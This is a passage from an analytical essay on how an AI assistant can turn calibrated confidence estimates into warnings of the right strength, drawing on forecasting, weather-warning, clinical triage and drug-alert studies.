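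*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the average calibration error is 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not is unaffected by the error, because both forecasts are on the correct side of 50%. A more cautious person, who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, would carry one on the 40% days even though the true chance is only 20%.

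Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss to cover all such people at once. It is the most that any decision-maker, facing any possible decision, could gain on average by replacing each prediction with the frequency observed for it. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 so that bigger stakes don't automatically count as bigger errors.

The 100 plans in the reliability-diagram example, where the average error was 11 points, show the difference. Someone with a threshold just above 10% loses an average of 5% of $L$ per plan because the assistant gave half the plans 10% instead of 20%. Someone with a threshold just below 80% loses an average of 6% of $L$ per plan because it gave a fifth of them 80% instead of 50%. The average error adds these two together, but nobody incurs both losses because no threshold lies in both gaps.

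Hu and Wu prove that the decision loss is at least the square of the average calibration error and at most twice that error. A small average error therefore guarantees that no user loses much by trusting the confidence estimates, whatever their threshold, but users may lose little even when it is large. This makes the decision loss the better measure for a general assistant, whose designer can't know what every user stands to lose. A designer who knows the decision can calculate the loss at the threshold for that decision.

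The errors that lead to bad decisions are those close to a threshold, and they can be tiny. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, imagine a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. This forecaster looks perfectly calibrated on a reliability diagram with a bin from 45% to 55%. But anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% will carry it every dry day and never have it when it rains.

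### Is the stated probability the best estimate?

The second premise is that the assistant's number is the *best available* estimate. For this to be true, the number must be more accurate than the base rate, which the assistant could always use instead by ignoring the individual case.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, compared the two in biology. They gave models a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell, along with the results of up to 16 related experiments. The model then stated the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis. This task is closer to estimating harm than the tasks in most calibration studies, because the model has to weigh incomplete evidence about a fact in the world.

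Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.277 and 0.288. The researchers had picked the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. A forecaster who ignored the evidence and said 50% every time would have scored 0.250, which is better than either model.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they were not told that half the hypotheses were true, and their probabilities were generally too low. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their ranking worse. The result also varied by subject. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 on links between genes and human traits, much better than the base rate, but 0.338 on the effects of drugs on cells.

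Miscalibration and the ability to tell cases apart both affect the Brier score, and together they explain nearly all of Claude Opus 5's result. Miscalibration added about 0.079 to the base-rate score of 0.250, and the model's ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones subtracted about 0.050. Correcting the miscalibration lowers the score to 0.200, which is better than the base rate, so the model's estimates did contain useful information about the hypotheses.

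So the second premise is false as stated, at least for these models on these questions. The base rate was a better estimate than the raw number, and a corrected version of the raw number was better than both.

Some users may still have been better off with the forecast than with the base rate. Richardson points out that a forecast's advantage over the base rate in Brier score equals its average value to a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecast can be worse than the base rate on that average and still help people with a particular threshold. Since real thresholds cluster at the low end, a designer should check whether the confidence estimate improves on the base rate at the threshold the assistant will use.

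Hoessly (2026) gives an exact test for this in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, derived for doctors deciding whom to treat. When the test is applied to warnings, using the stated probabilities is better than warning everyone if harm is less frequent than the threshold among the people the assistant would not warn. Using them is better than warning no one if harm is more frequent than the threshold among the people the assistant would warn.

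For the survey, the base rate of 5% is above the 3% threshold, so a designer who ignored the individual estimates would have the assistant warn every buyer. Using the estimates changes only what happens to buyers whose houses get less than 3%. Not warning them saves each an average of £200 if 2% of those houses are defective, but costs each an average of £600 if 6% are. To decide whether to use the estimates, the designer therefore needs to know only how often those houses are defective, and doesn't need a calibration curve or evidence that the estimates above 3% are accurate.

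Mishra, McClelland and colleagues note in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated medical model can do much better once corrected, even if it already beats both treating everyone and treating no one.

### Correcting the number from a track record

Correcting the assistant's probabilities requires past cases in which it stated a probability and the outcome later became known. Suppose surveyors have inspected 2,000 houses that the assistant had already assessed, 400 at each of five stated probabilities. The last three columns of this table of invented figures give the corrected probability by three common methods.

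| Stated | Defects in 400 houses | Binning | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2% | 2.8% | 2% |
| 2% | 24 | 6% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 5% | 16 | 4% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 10% | 36 | 9% | 8.4% | 9% |
| 20% | 48 | 12% | 11.9% | 12% |

Binning replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed among past cases in the same bin. It assumes nothing about how the error varies with the stated probability, but it reproduces random variation in the data. Here it would give a house rated 2% a higher risk than one rated 5%. With 24 defects in one group and 16 in the other, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

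Platt scaling fits a smooth curve through all the cases. It works on the log-odds of a probability, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and finds the slope $a$ and offset $b$ that best match the outcomes in

$$\text{logit}(\text{corrected}) = a \cdot \text{logit}(\text{stated}) + b.$$

In the table, the slope $a$ is about 0.48 and the offset $b$ is about −1.34. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities were too spread out. Because the curve has only two adjustable values, its fit stays stable when data are scarce, but it can't correct errors with a more complicated shape. Temperature scaling is simpler because it has no offset and only divides the log-odds by a single number. It can move probabilities towards or away from 50%, but not from one side of 50% to the other.

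Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step-shaped curve that never decreases. Where the observed frequency falls as the assistant's estimate rises, as it does between 2% and 5%, the method pools the two groups and assigns both their combined frequency, here 40 defects in 800 houses. It keeps the order of the assistant's estimates, apart from creating some ties, and otherwise uses only the outcomes to set the probabilities.

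The methods all give the same result on whether to warn. They leave houses rated 1% below the threshold and raise the buyer's 2% above it. Surveying the 400 houses rated 2% would cost £240,000 and prevent £480,000 of losses. The methods differ on how strong the warning should be near the 6% line, where a caution becomes a clear warning.

It may seem odd to insist that a correction preserve the assistant's order, but without some such restriction nobody could learn a correction at all. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, prove that if any correction is allowed, no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss. An assistant might state 2.01% for one house and 2.02% for the next, and never repeat a number. If the right correction for 2.01% could be completely different from the one for 2.02%, then each outcome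 would say nothing about any other number. When corrections have to keep the order, neighbouring cases inform each other and the problem becomes manageable. Gopalan and colleagues also show that isotonic regression comes close to the best order-preserving correction for every decision at once, so a designer doesn't need a separate correction for each user's threshold. (How many cases each method needs is a matter for the discussion of calibration evidence.)

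An assistant whose errors vary by subject needs more than one calibration curve. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a version of Platt scaling for forecasting questions from nine sources. All the sources share a slope and an offset, and each gets its own adjustment, which the fitting procedure keeps near zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. An assistant could treat subjects such as houses and mushrooms the same way. For a subject with few past cases, it would rely mostly on the shared correction, which might be badly wrong for that subject.

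Even systems that do the same job can need corrections in opposite directions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), language models' forecasts of events were overconfident, and correcting them meant moving them away from the extremes, towards the observed frequencies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several forecasts from a model. Platt scaling improved that system's scores by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1, probably because averaging had already pulled them to the middle. Using that kind of correction in a warning system could cause harm. With a slope of 1.5 and no offset, it would reduce the buyer's 2% to 0.3%.

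### A scale that can be repaired and an order that cannot

A correction could fit past cases and fail on new ones. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, using three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that work together on competition mathematics. Each copy privately proposes an answer and states its confidence, and the most confident one speaks next. The researchers collected 23,391 of these answers to 4,181 problems.

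Average confidence was 79.0% and accuracy was 51.8%, a gap of 27.2 points. The AUROC was 0.721. The researchers split the problems in two, fitted each correction on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves.

| Confidence | Average calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 27.8 points | 0.302 | 0.721 | 79.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 14.2 points | 0.242 | 0.722 | 58.0% |
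| Isotonic regression | 0.8 points | 0.208 | 0.720 | 51.8% |

Always stating 51.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.250. As in the biology test, the stated numbers did worse than the base rate and the corrected ones did better. The figure of 0.8 points makes isotonic regression look somewhat better than it is, since with different bins the figure was between 2.8 and 4.7. The improvement in Brier score does not depend on bins.

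Someone who wanted answers with at least a 70% chance of being right, and took the stated confidence literally, would have kept three-quarters of the answers, of which 59% were right. After isotonic regression corrected the confidence estimates, the same threshold kept only 14% of the answers, of which 91% were right.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, which was even more overconfident. Isotonic regression again nearly eliminated the calibration error on both mathematics and biology questions. But the AUROC only went from 0.537 to 0.540 in biology, and from 0.440 to 0.530 in mathematics, where the model had if anything been more confident in its wrong answers. Both corrected scores are hardly better than guessing. The corrected confidence estimates were close to the model's average accuracy for nearly every answer, so they were little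 more useful than that average for deciding which answers to trust.

Even for gpt-oss-120b, the correction is right only for the mix of problems in the study. The model's stated confidence was off by about 10 points on the easiest problems and by 31 to 41 points on most of the hard ones, so a single correction curve is likely to leave a hard-easy effect in place. The correction also shouldn't be applied to a different task. The best temperature for these mathematical answers was 4.35, which would turn the buyer's 2% into 29%.

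### Rain warnings in Devon

Weather services have long faced the same choice between raw numbers, corrected numbers and base rates. The Met Office sets a warning's colour using a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid in which each combination of likelihood and impact has a colour.

*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) examines an automatic tool that suggests a first draft of the warning to Met Office forecasters. The tool picks the warning's colour from a matrix of four impact levels and four likelihood levels, with the likelihood levels divided at 20%, 40% and 60%. If a forecast falls into several cells, the tool uses the most serious colour. For instance, a high likelihood of low-impact rain gives yellow and a low likelihood of high-impact rain gives amber, so a forecast with both gets an amber warning.

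A matrix like this is a confidence-weighted rule with the arithmetic left out, and Economou and colleagues object that nobody has stated the losses behind the colours. Without them, it is impossible to say whose interests the colours serve. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out further traps. The Met Office's published matrix has yellow cells in its lowest likelihood row, which taken literally would mean a permanent yellow warning, since severe weather is always at least unlikely. (In practice, forecasters require some real likelihood first.)

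Taggart and Wilke define each severity column as "this bad or worse", because treating the columns as separate outcomes can leave the more alarming of two forecasts without a warning. Suppose a service warns at 10%. With separate columns, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, while a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse produces a yellow one. Under Taggart and Wilke's definition, the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and gets its warning. An assistant's designer could easily treat severity levels as separate too, but an assistant judging a mushroom should compare its threshold for stomach trouble with the probability of stomach trouble or anything worse, including death.

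Economou and colleagues replaced the matrix with an explicit loss table. Their table for a typical member of the public combines the cost of preparing for rain with the damage that remains, on a scale where 100 is the worst result.

| Warning | Under 18 mm of rain | 18–25 mm | 25–30 mm | Over 30 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (none) | 0 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| Yellow | 4 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
| Amber | 12 | 28 | 31 | 34 |
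| Red | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

As with the house buyer's ladder, the rule is to choose the colour with the lowest expected loss. The researchers then applied this rule to three kinds of probability for rain in Devon, each covering a 12-hour period.

The long-run averages came from the winter of 2012–13, when 88% of periods had under 18 mm and 5% had over 30 mm. Based on these averages alone, the expected loss is 8.9 with a yellow warning and 10.3 with no warning, so under the rule the next winter would start with a yellow warning for every period, wet or dry.

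The raw forecasts came from the European weather centre, which runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting points. If 10 of the 51 runs produce heavy rain, the raw probability is about 20%. These probabilities were unreliable because they were too high for the heaviest rain and too low for the lesser categories.

The researchers corrected the forecasts with a simple form of binning. They noted which amount of rain was most common among the 51 runs, then looked up how often each actual amount had followed such a forecast in the past. They had little data for the two heaviest forecast categories, with only five periods in the first winter.

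Over 278 periods in the winter of 2013–14, the long-run averages led to the largest total loss, the raw forecasts to a smaller one, and the corrected forecasts to the smallest. The test covered only one county and one winter, and the losses were hypothetical, but the researchers found the same order for most of the other loss tables they tried for the public.

They also tried a table for a forecaster who mainly fears embarrassment and considers a red warning on a dry day nearly as bad as a missed storm. With the same corrected probabilities, this forecaster never issues a red warning, and correcting the forecasts reduces losses much less. The Met Office's tool issued only one red warning all winter, which is closer to what the forecaster's table recommends than to what the public's does. An AI company may have similar reasons to fear looking alarmist or negligent, and a loss table would at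 least show whether its assistant's warnings serve the company or the user.

The success of the raw forecasts matters most for an assistant with no track record. Their probabilities were wrong, but they rose before wet periods and fell before dry ones, which made them more useful than an accurate average that never changed. But in the biology test, raw probabilities that ranked cases well still scored worse than the base rate. So uncorrected probabilities can be worth using, but a designer can't assume that they are. For the house buyers, whether they are worth using depends on how many of the houses rated below 3% turn out to have a defect.

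## Setting warning strength by severity alone

A designer who distrusts the assistant's probabilities can use the severity-only rule, which gives all plans in the same severity class equally strong warnings. An assistant might mention harms that would take up the user's afternoon, caution about losses of a few hundred pounds, warn clearly about losses that take years to recover from, and object urgently to anything that could kill. It would give the buyer a clear warning and the forager an urgent objection, whatever their photographs showed.

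The rule is short, and anyone can check whether the assistant followed it. Overconfidence, rounding, and a user's insistence that nothing will go wrong can't change the strength of the warning.

### The hidden probability

Leaving out the individual probabilities does not get rid of probability. Suppose a warning of strength $s$ costs the user $a_s$ on average if the plan is safe and $b_s$ if it is not, as in the house buyer's table of four steps. For a plan with probability of harm $p$, the average cost is $(1-p)\,a_s + p\,b_s$. If every plan in the class gets the same step, the average cost over the whole class is

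$$(1-\pi)\,a_s + \pi\,b_s,$$

where $\pi$ is the average of all the individual probabilities, which is the base rate. The best single step for the class is therefore the step that would be best if every plan in it had exactly the base rate.

A designer who picks a warning step for a class is therefore also assuming a base rate, perhaps without noticing. With the house buyer's figures, a clear warning is the best choice when the probability of a defect is between 6% and 30%, so a designer who gives every buyer one is acting as if at least 6% of the houses were defective. The base rate in the example is 5%, which calls only for a caution.

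Classes based on severity alone also group together activities with very different base rates of harm. Eating a wild mushroom could kill someone, but so could swimming in the sea or driving to the shops, and urgent warnings about all three would be useless. An assistant could avoid this by counting only harms that are a realistic possibility, but it would then be using a probability threshold, even if it never stated a number.

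### One class that works and one that does not

The rule works for the mushroom. Of 1,000 foragers who believe they have the edible species, five have the deadly one. If the assistant urgently warns all 1,000 and they all listen, the warnings save five lives at the cost of £10,000 worth of food. If the assistant instead used its own estimates to pick out 900 mushrooms as safe and let those foragers eat, it would save £9,000 worth of food. But if just one of the 900 was deadly, the loss would be over a hundred times that amount, with a life valued at £1 million as before.

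The forager's warning threshold is so low that every plausible estimate is above it, so ignoring the differences between the estimates loses nothing.

House purchases are different. Suppose that in a new group of 1,000 buyers, 100 are buying houses with a 30% risk of a defect and 900 are buying houses with a 1% risk. On average 39 of the houses will be defective, a base rate of 3.9%. That is above the 3% threshold, so if all the buyers are treated alike, it is best to warn them all. The table assumes that every buyer who gets a warning orders a survey and nobody else does.

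| Who gets a warning | Spent on surveys | Defects missed | Loss from defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | 39 | £780,000 | £780,000 |
| Everybody | £600,000 | 0 | £0 | £600,000 |
| The 100 risky cases | £60,000 | 9 | £180,000 | £240,000 |

Warning only the risky group saves £360,000, even though it lets nine defects through. With four strengths of warning available, the saving is £288,000. If every buyer gets the same warning, the best choice is a caution, which costs £690,000 in total. Giving the 100 buyers in the risky group a clear warning and the other 900 a mention would cost £402,000. The caution costs more because it is too strong for most buyers and too weak for those who most need a warning.

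The assistant can beat the severity-only rule without sorting the houses very well. Suppose it puts some risky houses in the safe group and the same number of safe houses in the risky group. Warning only the group it labels risky is still better than warning everybody until 63 of the 100 risky houses are in the wrong group. The stated probabilities can also be wrong, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold.

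Setting warning strength by severity alone is better only if scaling warnings to the model's confidence estimates would leave too many people in danger without a warning. Some models' estimates have been unreliable enough to do this.

### When using confidence was worse than ignoring it

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced RiskEval, a test in which a model can answer a question or decline. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs a penalty $\lambda$, which the prompt announces and which ranges up to 100. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right should answer only if

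$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

That means being at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100. At the higher penalty, a 2% chance of error is enough reason to hold back, so the stakes are similar to the house buyer's.

The ten models almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

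The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are scaled to allow for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average confidence | Score, model decides | Score, formula decides |
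|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Wang and colleagues stress the improvement, which they take as a sign that the confidence was useful. But in their table, even with the formula deciding for them, all ten models scored below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, presumably because its stated confidence was seldom high enough for the formula to let it answer.

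RiskEval provides the best evidence for the severity-only rule, because a policy of equal caution in every case beat one that relied on the models' confidence. But declining a question only resembles giving a warning. Declining carries no penalty in RiskEval, whereas a needless warning costs the buyer £600 or at least tries their patience.

The result also depends on how often the models were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration error of 73 points, which suggests that only about one in eight of its answers was right. When nearly every answer is wrong, declining every question is close to the best policy. On an easy test it would be a bad policy, because a model that is right 99.5% of the time and faces a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer earns about 0.95 points per question by answering them all.

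The formula used the models' raw confidence. If it had used probabilities corrected with a long enough track record, a model would have answered only where that record was good enough and declined otherwise. Its score would then have been unlikely to fall below zero. So RiskEval gives a stronger reason to distrust raw confidence when the stakes are high than to ignore confidence altogether.

The test also gives reason for caution about the severity-only rule. The penalty in RiskEval represents the severity of a mistake, and the models didn't adjust for it either. A designer can't assume that an assistant will account for the severity of a harm just because the prompt tells it to.

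### Confidence that hardly varies

Medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is closer to warning. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. Each chatbot read a message from the patient or someone close to them, chose a level and rated its confidence.

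The chatbots rated their confidence "high" 95.6% of the time but chose the right level in only 53% of the trials. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies, all with "high" confidence. A confidence-weighted rule would have behaved almost exactly like one that ignored these ratings.

The urgency levels the chatbots chose were much more informative than their confidence ratings, which did not indicate when they had gone wrong. The chatbots recognised 94.5% of the emergencies, and when they missed one they always chose the next level down, assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 mistakes, 763 overstated the urgency. They could evidently tell serious cases from less serious ones to some extent.

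Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, found a similar fault in most of the models they tested, but not in the two most capable. Their benchmark, EHR2Dial-Triage, turns the records of 4,041 emergency department visits into conversations between a clinician and a patient. In one experiment, the models read a finished conversation and scored each of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent. The researchers looked at severe errors, in which a model chose level 4 or 5 for a patient whom the hospital had put at level 1 or 2.

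For most models with enough severe errors to compare, confidence was about as high on those errors as on correct answers, or higher, so no confidence cut-off could have caught the errors without rejecting many correct answers. But GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had lower average confidence on severe errors. They also ranked patients best, with average AUROCs of 0.711 and 0.763 across the five levels, compared with 0.517 to 0.671 for the other nine models.

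These models were still not safe for triage, since they rated around four patients in ten as less urgent than the hospital had. But their confidence carried some information about severe errors, so the case for ignoring it is weaker for them than for the other models.

### Severity is an estimate too

The severity-only rule assumes that an assistant can judge how bad a harm would be even when it can't judge how likely it is. That is reasonable for the mushroom, because anyone who knows about the deadly lookalike knows that a meal of it kills. But the assistant has to know about the lookalike and realise that it matters here. If it thinks the worst outcome is a bad taste, the rule calls for only a mention, and it uses no second estimate that could prompt a stronger warning.

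ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, has made mistakes of this kind. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies.

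That figure comes from only two conditions, each described with and without test results. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

In its explanations of the asthma cases, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". This judgement of severity depended on a judgement that the worst outcome was unlikely. An asthma attack can end in anything from a few hours of discomfort to death, so calling one "moderate" already involves estimating how likely those outcomes are. A rule based on the worst conceivable outcome would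 therefore treat every attack as an emergency. Restricting the rule to plausible outcomes would make it depend on the estimates it was meant to avoid.

ChatGPT Health also has a banner, rather like a severity-only rule, that offers a crisis line to people with suicidal thoughts. For one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the danger. In a wider set of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. A fixed response to a class of severe harms can therefore be no more reliable than the method used to identify cases in that class.

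*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) challenged the 52% figure. The original test made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six other models on the same 60 cases in four formats. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergency cases were not urgent enough.

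| Patient's message | Form of answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that fell short had been scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the models had typically told the patient to get help the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a home test result was high. Two AI judges had to reduce that advice to a single letter. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

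The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so the reply doesn't refute the criticism of it. The reply also can't show that only the scoring changed, because each format produced new answers and the models may have given different advice. It does show that measured judgements of urgency can change a great deal with the form of the question, and that doctors don't always agree on the right answer. A designer who replaces unreliable probabilities with severity levels may therefore be relying on judgements that are just as unreliable.

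More recent models have done better on a narrower task. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models three times on each of 50 urological cases, half of them emergencies. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, sent every emergency to hospital every time, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 93% of the time. The cases covered only ten types of problem and were neatly written, so they may have been easier than the messages real patients send.

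Cai and colleagues also consider a rule of always recommending the emergency department. It would miss no emergencies, but it would send the other 25 patients there too. DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8-MAX missed no emergencies either, and they sent none of those 25 patients to hospital. On these cases, at least, the rule would have been no safer than either model.

### The boy who cried wolf

The calculations for the 1,000 buyers assumed that people act on the warnings they get. They may not if most of those warnings are about harm that would not have happened. Under the severity-only rule, at the base rates in the original examples, this would be true of 95% of the warnings about houses and 99.5% of the warnings about mushrooms.

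*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the cost-loss model, starting with the fable. Calling out six villagers for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in total. Under the standard model, the boy should therefore warn whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

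Let $q$ be the share of people who act on a warning. When the probability of harm is $p$, a warning now leads to an average cost of

$$qC + (1-q)\,pL.$$

Roulston and Smith then suppose that forecasts are reliable and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that the forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds $w$. The share of warnings that turn out false is $(1-w)/2$, so raising $w$ makes false alarms rarer. People should then be more willing to listen, which is simplest to represent by setting $q = w$. If the precaution costs next to nothing, warnings prevent a share $w(1-w^2)$ of all losses.

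| Warn when the probability is above | False alarms | People who act | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 29% |

The best level is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, which is close to the 60% that the Met Office then used for its early warnings of severe weather. The standard model, by contrast, recommends warning at almost any probability when the precaution is so cheap. The severity-only rule corresponds to the top row, where the forecaster warns every time and nobody listens, so the warnings prevent nothing.

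That result follows from setting $q = w$, which Roulston and Smith chose because it makes the algebra easy. They also try $q = w^h$, where a larger $h$ means people have less patience with false alarms. With $h = 0$, everyone always acts, and the ordinary threshold is best. With $h = 0.2$, about 40% of people act when the forecaster warns above 1%, and 79% act when the forecaster warns above 30%. If the precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, warning only above about 30% cuts the average cost by half. But where high probabilities are rare and people are very impatient, raising the threshold saves less than 5%.

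Nobody knows the right value of $h$ for people using an AI assistant, and the choice of $h$ matters a good deal. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* describes a later model that also allows for declining trust after repeated false alarms. In that model too, the value of a forecast depends heavily on the assumed costs and penalties.

The model applies more to the other warnings that the forager sees than to the one about the mushroom. If the assistant has objected just as strongly to the forager's last 20 plans, the forager may not read the mushroom warning. The model doesn't imply that the assistant should stay silent until it is 58% sure that a mushroom is deadly. A photograph of a mushroom that looks edible is unlikely to justify that figure, so under such a rule the forager would never get a warning.

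The same effect makes the severity-only rule worse for the buyers. If warning all 1,000 leads half of them to ignore the advice, regardless of their own house's risk, the total cost rises from £600,000 to £690,000. On average, ignoring a warning saves a buyer £400 when the risk is 1% but costs them £5,400 when it is 30%.

### Severity levels in hospital software

Hospitals have tried something close to the severity-only rule on a large scale. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that can interact badly, the prescribing software interrupts with an alert. In many systems, a commercial database grades these interactions by severity. Doctors override most of the alerts. A natural remedy is to keep only the alerts for the most severe interactions, in the hope that doctors will heed them more.

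In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began choosing which drug interaction alerts to show by severity alone, switching off the "intermediate" ones and keeping the "severe" ones, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of interaction alerts over five months fell from 19,217 to 4,461. The share that doctors accepted, by cancelling the order, rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

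Even that small rise may not mean that doctors paid more attention. The researchers could not separate the two grades of alert in the earlier data. Suppose doctors had received the same 4,461 severe alerts before the change and accepted the same 175. The remaining 223 acceptances would have come from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%, and the overall rate would have been the observed 2.1%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average acceptance rate without changing anyone's behaviour.

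Doctors did not take more notice of the other kinds of alert either. They accepted 7.7% of the alerts about duplicate prescriptions both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If false alarms had been the main reason for ignoring alerts, removing so many of them should have helped more. Doctors may have already lost faith in the system, or the alerts may have been badly designed. They all used the same font and colour, and they appeared only when the doctor was about to sign the orders.

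Very severe grades don't guarantee attention either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that the software at the university hospital in Leuven produced 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions over two years, and that doctors overrode 88.2% of them. The most common type concerned patients on two drugs that prevent blood clots, and doctors overrode 92.4% of those alerts.

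An override can be correct, because the doctor may know that the patient needs both drugs and plan to watch for side effects. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that a panel of experts considered grading by severity one of the most important ways to reduce overriding. But the companies that supply the grades seldom have information about the individual patient, so they grade each interaction for an average patient, just as the severity-only rule treats every house as having the base rate.

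The experts also thought that severity should reflect the benefits of taking the two drugs together as well as the risks. One argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a safer alternative is easy to find. This is sensible, but it makes "severity" include the burden of the precaution as well as the size of the harm. A designer who refined an assistant's severity levels in the same way would gradually rebuild the warning threshold without writing down the probability it needs.

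## Discounting a probability for one's own unreliability

Some designers will have too few past cases to correct the assistant's probabilities from a track record, but will still know roughly how often its assessments are uninformative. They can use the reliability discount, which is calculated from the stated probability, how often an assessment is informative, and how often harm occurs when the assessment is uninformative.

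Suppose 1,000 buyers send photographs of their houses, and the assistant gives each house a 2% probability of a hidden defect. In 800 cases the photographs show bare walls and the estimate is right, so 16 of those houses have a defect. In the other 200 cases fresh plaster covers the walls, so the photographs don't show whether there are cracks. Sellers sometimes plaster over cracks, and 10% of these 200 houses, or 20, have a defect. Altogether, 36 of the 1,000 houses, or 3.6%, have a defect.

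In general, let $p$ be the stated probability, $r$ the chance that the assessment is informative, and $b$ the frequency of harm among cases where it is uninformative. The discounted probability is

$$p' = r\,p + (1-r)\,b.$$

The survey is worth its cost when the probability of a defect is above 3%, so discounting the assistant's estimate for its unreliability strengthens this buyer's warning from a mention to a caution. More than half of the expected defects are in the 200 houses the assistant had no information about.

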